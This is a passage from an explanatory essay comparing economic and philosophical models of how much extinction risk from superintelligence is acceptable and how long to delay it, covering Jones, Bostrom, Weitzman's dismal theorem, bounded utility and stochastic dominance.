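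Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and several other inputs. The best amount to spend on safety averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, and in 65% of the simulations it was at least 1%. In 33% it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending reduced it too little. Making spending one-fifth as effective as in the baseline also reduces the best amount to zero. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That conclusion is reasonable if safety spending works about as well as he assumes, but he chose the range of effectiveness without data on how much risk a dollar removes.

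Growiec and Prettner get even larger numbers. With logarithmic utility, society should be willing to give up 87.5% of its consumption forever to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They assume that the payment removes the risk completely, so the figure is an upper limit on what safety work could be worth.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models safety research and delay together. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, building more capable AI and safety research. If it develops AI at full speed, the chance of irreversibly losing control of AI is 75%, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. The company could instead do safety research first and then follow the same development path it would have taken at full speed, finishing up to a year late. In the scenario Gan highlights, this lowers the risk to 8%, and customers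 lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

If losing control meant extinction, even this 8% risk would be above Jones's cutoff for growth alone at γ = 2, though well below the 29% cutoff that applies if AI halves mortality. Gan's result also depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If the research is less productive than the scenario requires, the company can't keep both the danger and the delay within their limits.

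Individual companies may not choose what would be best for humanity. Jones told Gilson that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company reasons that the danger would remain if it alone slowed down, and that it may be safer than its rivals. He suggested taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

### Whether extinction is worse than the deaths it causes

Jones's models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. Jones notes that many people consider the risk of extinction much worse, and that accounting for this could lower the cutoffs.

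One reason to think extinction is worse than individual deaths is that a population can't recover from it. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows that having children can partly or fully offset individual mortality risk, but nothing offsets the risk of extinction. A greater threat of extinction also makes people more impatient, because the future is less likely to exist, and this makes them less willing to invest in preventing extinction.

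The second model does count future generations, but with Jones's baseline discounting, everything more than a century from now makes up only about 14% of the value of a future with constant utility. Someone who cares more about later generations can discount less, and Jones tries this with infinite consumption. When γ is 2 and mortality doesn't change, discounting less lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction then destroys a more valuable future. The cutoff approaches zero as the discounting does.

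But if AI halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. The calculation then includes the benefits of longer lives for a huge number of future people, which outweigh even a very high chance that none of them will exist. With slightly less discounting still, only the future with AI would have infinite value.

The 91% cutoff assumes that without AI, mortality stays at 1% forever. If ordinary medical progress would also halve mortality, but a century later than AI would, the cutoff falls to about 39%. So for people who care about the distant future, it matters whether refusing AI today would mean losing its medical benefits permanently or only getting them later.

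## Bostrom's model of superintelligence as risky surgery

Jones's cutoffs depend heavily on how much future generations count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive now, an approach known as a person-affecting view. On an impersonal view, people who might live in the future also count, even if today's choices determine whether they will ever exist.

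Bostrom compares AI development to risky surgery for severe heart disease. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but without it the patient will soon die of the disease. He prefers this analogy to Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use, because anyone who refuses to play roulette is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

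### The 97% result

The average person alive today has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If superintelligence goes well, Bostrom assumes that rejuvenation treatments will keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, life expectancy is 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

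(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%.

This is the earlier cutoff formula with years of life as the score. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the cutoff rises to 98.6%. The cutoff falls to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, and to 20% if it adds ten, roughly the gain the expert panel forecast for Americans.

Launching at the cutoff would give everyone a 97% chance of dying immediately and a 3% chance of living for centuries. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader pointed out that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model is meant to show only that life expectancy rises under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is "acceptable". He added that killing people deliberately may be morally different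 from allowing technology to advance, and that some people care about inequality in lifespans.

### How long to wait for safer AI

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Let p be the current chance that a launch kills everyone, and suppose that research lowers it by a fraction r each year. Waiting another year reduces the risk by r × p. But one person in 40 dies during that year and loses a chance of 1 − p of living to 1,400. Waiting is therefore worthwhile, roughly, while

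r × p > (1 − p) / 40.

For example, if the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by 2 percentage points. The loss from waiting is a fortieth of 80%, also 2 points, so the gain and loss are almost equal. The exact calculation gives a best delay of eight months.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
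| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. The column for a starting risk of 50% shows both cases. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting a year removes half a percentage point of risk but does harm equivalent to 1.25 points, so the model recommends launching immediately, with an even chance of killing everyone. If the risk falls by 90% a year, it drops from 50% to 5% in the first year, and soon the remaining risk is too small to justify more deaths from other causes. The model recommends the longest delays at intermediate rates, when research is fast enough to be worth waiting for but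 slow enough to take many years.

(For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the paper prints a delay of 14.3 years. A reader noticed that the formula gives 31.4.)

### Discounting, quality of life and the value of extra years

Bostrom then adds three refinements cumulatively. The cutoffs in the table below follow from his formulas and apply when safety never improves. The delays are his own results for a risk that falls by 10% a year.

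| Model | Highest risk at which launching beats never launching | Best delay, starting risk 20% | Best delay, starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count 3% less per year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life is also twice as good afterwards | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also have diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

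Discounting has the largest effect on the cutoff. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years at full value, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Superintelligence then less than doubles the value of a person's life expectancy, so the cutoff drops to 44%.

The better life would be after superintelligence, the earlier the best launch date, but only up to a point. If future benefits are discounted at 3% a year and the risk falls by 10% a year, waiting is better than launching whenever the risk is above 34%, even if the future would be infinitely good. This is because a short wait at that level of risk improves the odds of reaching that future, and those odds matter more the better the future is. In Jones's model, an infinitely valuable future justified almost any risk because society could only accept AI or refuse it.

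If life would be no better after superintelligence, people who discount the future heavily should wait longer to launch it, because the centuries they might gain count for little. A large improvement in quality of life reverses this effect, and they should launch sooner to get the improvement earlier.

Bostrom models the diminishing value of extra years with a risk-aversion coefficient (γ) of 0.26, taken from studies in health economics. It applies to years of life, so it isn't comparable with Jones's values for consumption. Without discounting, a person with this γ and 40 years left would accept a coin flip between dying immediately and living another 103 years. Anyone with 40 years left who would refuse that bet has a higher γ.

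Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't change his overall results much, but he tests only values of the risk-aversion parameter γ from 0.15 to 0.35. With the other inputs in the last row unchanged, a γ of 0.9 would lower the cutoff from 61% to 12%. If γ is 1 or above, his utility function makes immediate death infinitely bad, so no risk of it would be acceptable. The studies behind his figure covered ordinary lifespans, so they are weak evidence of how people would value a thousand extra years.

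Even with all three refinements, the recommended launches are dangerous. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when there is still a 21% chance of killing everyone.

### Pausing before or after the capability exists

The models so far assume that somebody could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions by dividing the wait into two phases. In the first, nobody can build the system yet, and researchers have to study weaker ones. In the second, the system exists but its developers hold it back from full deployment. He expects safety to improve fastest at the start of the second phase, because researchers can finally test the real system and use its abilities in their work. He expects progress to slow later as they run out of easy problems.

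In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. A starting risk of 50% would fall to 39% by the time the system is ready, 27% after the first four months and 20% a year later. In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch is at that point, 1.3 years into the pause. Waiting another year would lower the risk by only about one more percentage point.

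If the decision-maker could also speed up the first phase, the best strategy in the model would be to skip it entirely and still pause for 1.3 years at the end. The risk at launch would then be 26% instead of 20%, but launching five years earlier would save the 12% of people who would otherwise have died during those years. This is how Bostrom arrives at his motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means that developers should move quickly until they have the capability and then be ready to slow down before they fully deploy it.

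The motto depends on the burst of safety progress at the end. A burst is reasonable to expect, but Bostrom chose its size and length for illustration. He also assumes that hurrying through the first phase sacrifices only the safety work that would have been done in those years. If a hurried developer built a more dangerous system, or had less chance to pause afterwards, the case for speed would be weaker.

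The second of these problems already looks serious. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this requires no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. However, he estimates current leads at "a small number of months", which is shorter than the pause his model recommends. A longer pause would probably need governments to impose it or countries to agree on it. He worries that such a pause could push development into secret or military programmes, or become permanent. Waiting would also do more harm if nearly superintelligent systems made the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people make biological weapons.

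### Safety tests instead of a launch date

In the last version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. The chance that it would kill everyone could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and at first all seven values are equally likely. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth. A system with a risk of 30% fails a test 30% of the time, so a dangerous system can pass by luck. After every result, the decision-maker updates how likely each of the seven values is and chooses whether to launch or keep working.

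If the system already exists, the average risk falls from 50% to 40% by the time of the first test. A pass lowers the estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. The tests identify terrible systems well but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

With tests, the best plan is a rule for choosing when to launch based on the evidence. In the scenario where the capability is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year, the best fixed pause is 1.3 years for every system. With tests, the average pause ranges from 1.1 years for the safest systems to 5.5 years for the most dangerous, and the average risk at launch falls from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, testing shortens the average wait by two years and slightly raises the risk at launch, but still improves the expected result. The gains in expected utility are small, at most 3.6% across the eight scenarios, partly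 because Bostrom assumes weak and infrequent tests.

Expected-value reasoning can therefore recommend an adaptive plan. A planner can keep using probabilities and still decide in advance which test results should delay a launch, much as flood planners set triggers for changing course. But the calculation needs more inputs than a simple choice between launching and refusing does. The planner has to estimate the initial probabilities, the reliability of the tests and the speed of safety research. Bostrom also points out that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

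### Counting everyone who might ever live

Bostrom reached a very different result in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, which takes the impersonal view. As he now summarises it, even very long delays to technology can in theory be best if they lower the risk of extinction. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years if it survives. Waiting ten million years would use up 1% of that time, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by about one percentage point.

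A year's delay loses a fortieth of the benefits for people alive today, because that share of them die during the year, but only a billionth of the benefits for the billion-year future. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is eight months for existing people and about 160 years for everyone who might live in the next billion years. After 160 years, the risk would be about one in a hundred million.

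That figure assumes that nothing else could destroy humanity in the meantime. If other dangers that superintelligence would remove had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, the best delay would be about 29 years. The best delay can therefore differ by decades between the two views, even when every probability is the same.

Even modest concern for future generations makes a large difference. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated that, in the same example, the delay would grow from eight months to 11 years if people were willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. The risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%, but roughly a quarter of the people alive at the start would die while waiting.

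Bostrom planned to analyse the impersonal view in the new paper as well, but left it out for length and says he may never get to it. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, considers this irresponsible. He argues that Bostrom can disown any reckless conclusion as merely what the person-affecting view implies, but is still responsible for choosing to publish the person-affecting half first. Bostrom told his readers that he doesn't endorse this view as the whole truth. He treats it as one of several ethical theories that each have some influence in a "moral parliament", and thinks it is worth working out what each one implies.

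### What existing people want

The model also leaves out much of what people alive today care about. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that they want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children does favour a longer wait, but that many people also have elderly parents who would benefit from a shorter one. In the paper he suggests these two concerns roughly cancel out. He thinks AI could help people understand the world, and that the wish for the world to continue belongs in the analysis he postponed.

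This last reply is the weakest. If living people want humanity to survive them, extinction goes against their wishes, and a calculation about their interests should include that. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a similar point. Bostrom answered that governments mostly act for their current citizens and spend relatively little on future generations. Habryka agreed that people care less about future generations, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The calculation with a 10% sacrifice supports Habryka, since people who care much more about themselves than about posterity would still wait years longer.

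Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, and Haggstrom thinks developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He doubts the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom answered a similar complaint from Kulveit by saying that a patient can benefit from an analysis of the risks no matter who makes the final decision. That is true, but launching superintelligence, unlike surgery, would also endanger everyone who had refused it.

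### Unequal benefits and the assumed rejuvenation

Bostrom thinks the differences in people's circumstances strengthen the case for speed. Old and sick people have less time to wait, and poor people, as in Jones's model, have less to lose. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the best delay. It would be longer if life beyond about 70 added little value, because the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects that premise, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

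However, the calculations assume that everyone gets the rejuvenation treatments. One reader asked what would happen if only billionaires got them. Because the calculations use average life expectancy, the cutoff can stay high even when most people gain nothing. If one person in ten received the treatments and everyone else still had 40 years to live, the average would be 176 years and the simple cutoff would still be 77%. At that cutoff, nine people in ten would be accepting a 77% chance of death for no gain in lifespan. Bostrom's paper places most questions about who would receive the benefits outside its scope.

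Another reader worried that a few powerful people could use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. If that outcome were as bad as 1,400 years of life would be good, the cutoff for acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 49%.

Several readers called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that he chose it somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high, and said that the later models don't depend on it so heavily. He is right about longer lives, since with 3% discounting, living forever is worth 33.3 years at full value and living for 1,400 years is worth 32.6. Shorter lives make much more difference. If superintelligence added only ten years and didn't make life better, the cutoff with discounting would be 9%, so much of Bostrom's result depends on assuming that superintelligence will cure ageing.

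Bostrom accepts that better longevity medicine, or preserving people's bodies for later revival, would also justify waiting longer, but he notes that progress in longevity medicine has been slow and that few people choose preservation. In his scenario with the capability five years away and a starting risk of 50%, an early cure for ageing would extend the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. He doesn't estimate how likely such a cure is without superintelligence, so he treats it only as a separate scenario.

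### Whether the paper is a case for speed

Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Kulveit expected people to quote the surgery comparison and the motto as general support for acceleration anyway. Bostrom admitted this was "plausible" and said he had no talent for staying on message. Haggstrom fears that policymakers will take the paper literally, and that it will encourage Dario Amodei in particular to push ahead.

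Haggstrom describes Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing, and points out that it sometimes recommends launching immediately at a 95% risk. It does so only when future years count equally and safety research makes no progress. The paper does support hurrying towards the capability in many scenarios, and it often accepts a final risk of around 20%, but it gives much less support to deploying the system as soon as it is ready. When the starting risk is 20%, some pause before deployment is best in seven of Bostrom's eight scenarios, and at 50%, a pause is best in all eight.

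## Climate catastrophe and averages that have no finite value

Jones and Bostrom reach different answers about acceptable risk, but in nearly all of their calculations the expected value of going ahead with AI is finite. For some catastrophes, the expected value may not be finite. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued this about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) and called his result the "dismal theorem".

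### How an unknown spread makes the loss infinite

Weitzman sets today's consumption at 1 and writes C for consumption about two centuries from now, after subtracting climate damage. He works with its logarithm, Y = log C. If Y is 0, consumption hasn't changed, and if Y is −10, it has fallen to about 1/22,000 of today's level. In the simplest version, Y follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a known average. Nobody knows how wide the curve is, partly because nobody knows how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases.

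People learn about the width from a limited number of observations, n, such as n scientific studies. Many widths fit the data, so a forecast has to combine bell curves of all these widths, with more weight on those that fit better. The very wide curves get little weight, but far from the centre they supply almost all of the probability. The combined curve is a Student-t distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has heavy tails (these economists call them "fat"). Far out, its density shrinks in proportion to 1/|Y|^(n+k), where k is the strength of prior knowledge.

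The last assumption is a standard utility function, in which an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−γ), or e^(−γY). Strictly, the theorem is about the expected value of this marginal utility, which is, apart from discounting, how much consumption people today should give up to provide one extra, guaranteed unit in the future. To calculate it, one multiplies e^(−γY) by the probability density of Y and adds up the products over all values of Y.

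Suppose that n + k is 30 and γ is 2. Each time the fall in Y doubles, the density shrinks by a factor of about a billion, but marginal utility is squared. A fall in Y from −10 to −20 raises marginal utility by a factor of about 500 million, so the product of density and marginal utility shrinks. A fall from −20 to −40 raises marginal utility by a factor of about 2 × 10^17, so the product grows, and it keeps growing without limit as Y falls further. The expected value is therefore infinite. More data would only mean that Y has to fall further before the product starts to grow. If the width of the bell curve were known exactly, its density would shrink fast enough to keep the expected value finite.

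When γ is above 1, expected utility itself is minus infinity for the same reason. Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up nearly all its income for even a small reduction in warming. Weitzman doesn't recommend this, perhaps because the infinity comes entirely from levels of consumption at which nobody would be alive. In the example, consumption at Y = −20 is about one 500-millionth of today's.

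### Which assumptions do the work

*On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks* notes that critics have questioned whether the theorem matters for choosing a climate policy, whether the tails are heavy, and whether utility behaves as the theorem assumes. William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, raised all three objections. He first argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, and developed the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010).

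Nordhaus uses a simpler model to show that a heavy tail alone doesn't make expected marginal utility infinite. If the chance that consumption falls below a level c shrinks in proportion to c^a, expected marginal utility is infinite only when γ is at least as large as a. In Weitzman's model, any γ above zero is enough because the heavy tail is in the logarithm of consumption, and a moderately heavy tail in the logarithm is an extremely heavy one in consumption itself.

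To estimate how heavy the tail is, Nordhaus looked at changes in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the periods and by more than half in about 1%. His estimates of a were around 4 for economic disasters in general and about 2.3 for the most extreme. Using a value of 3, he concluded that γ would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. However, he estimated a from cumulative probabilities and then used a condition meant for densities. The correct threshold for γ is 3 when a is 3, and about 2.3 for the most extreme disasters, which is not far above the 2 that Weitzman uses.

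This evidence only weakly supports either side. The countries in the sample collapsed while the rest of the world could still trade with them and send aid, which wouldn't be possible in a global collapse.

The utility function is easier to criticise. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that could be deflected for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, humanity should pay even if the chance of a collision is one in 10^1,000,000. People do not behave this way, and it is hard to see why they should. The theorem therefore depends mainly on letting consumption fall arbitrarily close to zero while its marginal value rises without limit. This assumption turns the heavy tail from the statistical argument into an infinite loss.

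Nordhaus also notes that the theorem doesn't compare policies. If nothing could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, they would be equally likely whatever society did, so they would have no bearing on what it should do. An infinite expected loss matters to a decision only if the options differ in how likely they make the extremes.

### Putting a limit on the worst outcome

The obvious remedy is to treat the worst outcome as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. Robert Pindyck of MIT tries this in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010). He suggests that the marginal value of consumption should stop rising as consumption falls, perhaps at a level based on the value of a human life or a large multiple of it.

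In Pindyck's model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of today's level. He compares a thin-tailed and a heavy-tailed distribution for T. Both give a roughly 10% chance of more than 4.5°C of warming, but the chance of more than 10°C is 0.7% with the thin tail and 4% with the heavy one. If γ is 2 and marginal utility has no cap, the expected marginal utility of consumption is 13 times today's with the thin tail and infinite with the heavy tail. His formulas give the following results if marginal utility stops rising once consumption falls to a given level.

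| Consumption at which marginal utility stops rising | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 17% of today's | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |

In the first row, the thin-tailed distribution gives society more reason to prevent warming than the heavy-tailed one, because it puts more probability on warming of two to four degrees, which is already very damaging in this model. Pindyck concludes that the whole distribution matters, and that economists have paid too much attention to whether its tail is heavy.

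The lower rows support Weitzman's reply to his critics. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011), he calls infinity "a side show". He agrees that economists can easily remove it by capping utility or cutting off the tail, but argues that the result then depends on where they put the limit. Moving the limit from 9% of today's consumption to 0.1% hardly changes the result with the thin tail, but makes it 23 times as large with the heavy tail. Nobody has good evidence about where the limit should be.

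Weitzman's original paper already assumes that consumption can't fall below a fatal level, which he derives from the value people place on staying alive. In one example, survival is worth 1,000 times current consumption, because the catastrophe would end civilisation as well as individual lives. With γ at 2, people should give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of the catastrophe. If survival is worth 100 times consumption, roughly the usual value of a single life, the same formula gives 33%. Jones's utility function has the same form, but he compares a year of life with a year of consumption and gets a value of six, which would lower the answer to 3%. These answers differ by a factor of almost 30, even with the same probability and no heavy tail.

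When Nordhaus objected to the utility function, Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009) that Nordhaus used the same function in his own climate models. Weitzman wrote that Nordhaus, by pointing out that the function can produce extreme results, "is making my case for me". This is a good reply to anyone who trusts the models' precise recommendations, but it doesn't show that the extreme results are right.

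Weitzman also argues that someone who gives equal credence to a heavy-tailed and a thin-tailed model should lean towards the policy the heavy-tailed one supports, because wrongly dismissing that model would be much worse than wrongly accepting it. He compares this to buying fire insurance when two equally credible advisers disagree about whether it is needed. The argument is reasonable when the losses are finite, but it is too strong when one model gives an infinite loss, because a 1% credence in that model would then decide the policy as firmly as a 50% credence.

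### Several catastrophes at once

An estimate of how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe can be too high if it leaves out other possible catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Pindyck imagines 12 possible catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10% of GDP if it were the only one. Society can't spend 120% of GDP, so it has to spend less on each. A smaller effect raises the amount worth spending, because a world made poorer by other disasters has more to lose from the next one.

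In the original paper on the dismal theorem, Weitzman argues that the existence of other dangers is no reason to ignore heavy tails in climate change. He lists about half a dozen comparable threats, including "runaway computer systems", but thinks climate change is more worrying than the rest. He bases this on how much people know about each danger. Astronomers have records of asteroid orbits and past impacts, which support a very low estimate of the risk, but nobody has previously observed a release of greenhouse gases as rapid as the current one. By the same standard, superintelligence would also be a danger with very little evidence about the tail.

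However, having little evidence about the tail doesn't by itself make the expected loss infinite. Jones's models assign extinction a value of zero, so the worst outcome has a finite value. Weitzman's problem of choosing that value remains, and the choice accounts for most of the difference between Jones's cutoffs and the much lower ones of Growiec and Prettner.

### Gains without limit

Weitzman was concerned with losses, but the Student-t distribution has heavy tails on both sides. On the logarithmic scale, very large increases in consumption are as likely as equally large decreases. When the risk-aversion coefficient γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so the possible gains can't make up for the infinite expected loss. When γ is below 1, utility has a lower limit but no upper limit, and expected utility becomes plus infinity. The same forecast can therefore justify unlimited caution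 or unlimited optimism, depending on whether γ is above or below 1.

Value has neither a floor nor a ceiling if, for example, every happy future life counts as a gain and every miserable one as a loss, with no limit on the number of either. The expected gains and expected losses can then both be infinite, in which case their sum is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

The philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek showed how strange this can be in *Vexing Expectations* (2004). In their "Pasadena game", a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this happens on the first toss, the player wins $2. On the second toss, the player loses $2, on the third, wins $2.67, and on the fourth, loses $4. In general, the payoff when the first head comes on toss n is

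(−1)^(n−1) × 2^n / n.

The chance of this is 1/2^n, so multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order, the terms add up to log 2, or about 0.69. Taking two losses after each gain (1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …) gives about 0.35, and taking two gains before each loss gives about 1.04. The terms can be ordered to produce any total, because the gains and the losses each add up to infinity.

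The player receives only one of the possible payoffs, so the order of the tosses isn't the natural sequence for adding them, though it may seem to be. An expected value shouldn't depend on the order in which the possible results are listed, so the game has no expected value.

Any option with even a tiny chance of leading to the Pasadena game has no expected value either. Someone who gave both racing and halting a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to such a game could not use expected value to choose between them, however much they knew about the likelier outcomes.

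Nover and Hájek also describe the "Altadena game", which pays a dollar more than the Pasadena game whatever the coin does. It is obviously the better game, but comparing expected values can't show this. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran later pointed out that the average payoff over a very large number of Pasadena games will probably be close to log 2 dollars, or about 69 cents. That might be a good reason to value the game at 69 cents if one could play it many times. It is less helpful for a decision about human survival, which nobody can repeat.

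### What bounded utility repairs and what it costs

*Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* points out that gambles with infinite expected utility are inconsistent with the axioms of expected utility theory. One can either exclude such gambles, and with them many of the heavy-tailed distributions that climate economists use, or give utility both a floor and a ceiling. With these limits, every gamble has an expected utility between the two, whatever its probabilities, so the Pasadena game has a definite value and the Altadena game has a higher one.

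Bounded utility also solves a problem with tiny probabilities of vast value. If value has no ceiling, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a good enough outcome can be better than any given sure benefit. Philosophers call this fanaticism. It would let a very speculative story about the distant future outweigh everything people know about the present. A ceiling prevents this by limiting how much value any outcome can add.

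For example, suppose that a future with N good lives has a utility of N/(N + K), where K is the number of lives at which utility reaches one half. Utility then rises from 0 toward 1 as N grows. If K is 100 billion and 8 billion people are alive, saving one life for certain adds about nine trillionths to utility. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a better future adds less than one trillionth, no matter how many lives that future contains.

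The first drawback is that somebody has to choose K. With K at 100 billion, a guaranteed future of 10 trillion lives has a utility of 0.99. Someone with this utility function would refuse a 1% risk of extinction even in return for an infinite number of lives. If K is 10 trillion, the guaranteed future has a utility of 0.5, and the cutoff for acceptable risk rises to 50%. This dependence on K is Weitzman's objection applied to the best outcome instead of the worst.

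Another drawback is that the value of helping people depends on how many others exist. Suppose astronomers discover 10 trillion people living good lives in a distant galaxy, and K is still 100 billion. Total utility is now so close to the ceiling that saving one life adds almost 9,000 times less than before. The one-in-a-trillion gamble also loses value, but by a smaller factor, and with a large enough prize it becomes better than saving the life. It is hard to believe that people whom neither option affects should change which one is better. Near the floor, a further disaster would similarly seem almost harmless because things were already so bad.

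These drawbacks don't rule out bounded utility. Anyone who rejects it has to accept fanaticism or find another way to limit the influence of tiny probabilities.

### Choosing without an expected value

The philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes another approach in *Exceeding Expectations* (2020), based on stochastic dominance, a way of comparing options that doesn't require an average. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. The Altadena game stochastically dominates the Pasadena game.

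Stochastic dominance settles few choices by itself. A 10% chance of saving 11 lives has a higher expected value than saving one life for certain, but it doesn't dominate, since it has a 90% chance of saving nobody. Tarsney proposes including everything else of value in the world. People are very uncertain about this background value, and he argues that their uncertainty has heavy tails in both directions. If the total is what matters, we should judge an option by how it changes the chances of reaching each possible total.

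Suppose the background value, measured in lives, has an even chance of being within 1,000 of zero and otherwise could be almost anything, good or bad. A Cauchy distribution fits this description, and its tails are so heavy that it has no average, so the expected total is undefined for both options. Even so, a 10% chance of saving 11 lives gives better odds of reaching any given total than saving one life for certain. Saving one life moves the whole distribution up by one, while the gamble moves a tenth of it up by 11, an average of 1.1. Because the background is so spread out, the option with the larger average shift has better odds at every level.

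In this way, stochastic dominance recovers many of the recommendations of expected value, even where expected values don't exist, but it doesn't do so for tiny probabilities of vast stakes. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives saves 1,000 lives on average. But saving one life for certain raises the chance of reaching a total near the middle of the distribution by about 1 in 3,000, while the gamble raises the chance of reaching any total by at most one in a million. The gamble is better for reaching totals far from the middle, whether very high or very low. Neither option dominates, so someone who relies on stochastic dominance alone may choose either.

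This result is attractive because it lets people ignore extreme long shots without putting a ceiling on value. But the boundary between a long shot and an ordinary risk still depends on the background. If the background's typical size were a billion lives instead of 1,000, the one-in-a-million gamble would dominate after all. The answer therefore depends on the spread of the background, which is another number nobody can measure.

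The approach may also be least useful for the largest decisions, because it works best when the background uncertainty is large compared with the stakes. If the choice between racing and halting would affect most of the value there will ever be, background uncertainty can't smooth out the difference between the good and bad outcomes. Racing gives a better chance of a very good future but a lower chance of keeping at least what people have now, so neither option dominates.

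### Two peaks are not enough

Expecting both very good and very bad outcomes from AI doesn't by itself cause any of these problems. If the best and worst outcomes have finite scores, even a trillion and minus a trillion, the expected score lies between them. An expected value can be infinite or undefined only if there is no finite limit to how good or bad the outcomes can be, as with some heavy-tailed distributions. Anyone who argues that the expected value is infinite or undefined for AI therefore has to defend the claim that the possible gains or losses are unlimited, not just extreme.

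## A large disagreement about AI risk under several decision rules

Even when every expected value is finite, calculating it requires a probability of catastrophe, and well-informed people can disagree about that probability by a factor of more than 100. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute spent two months trying to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

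### Eight weeks of argument

The researchers recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the researchers expected to put that chance above 10%. The two groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

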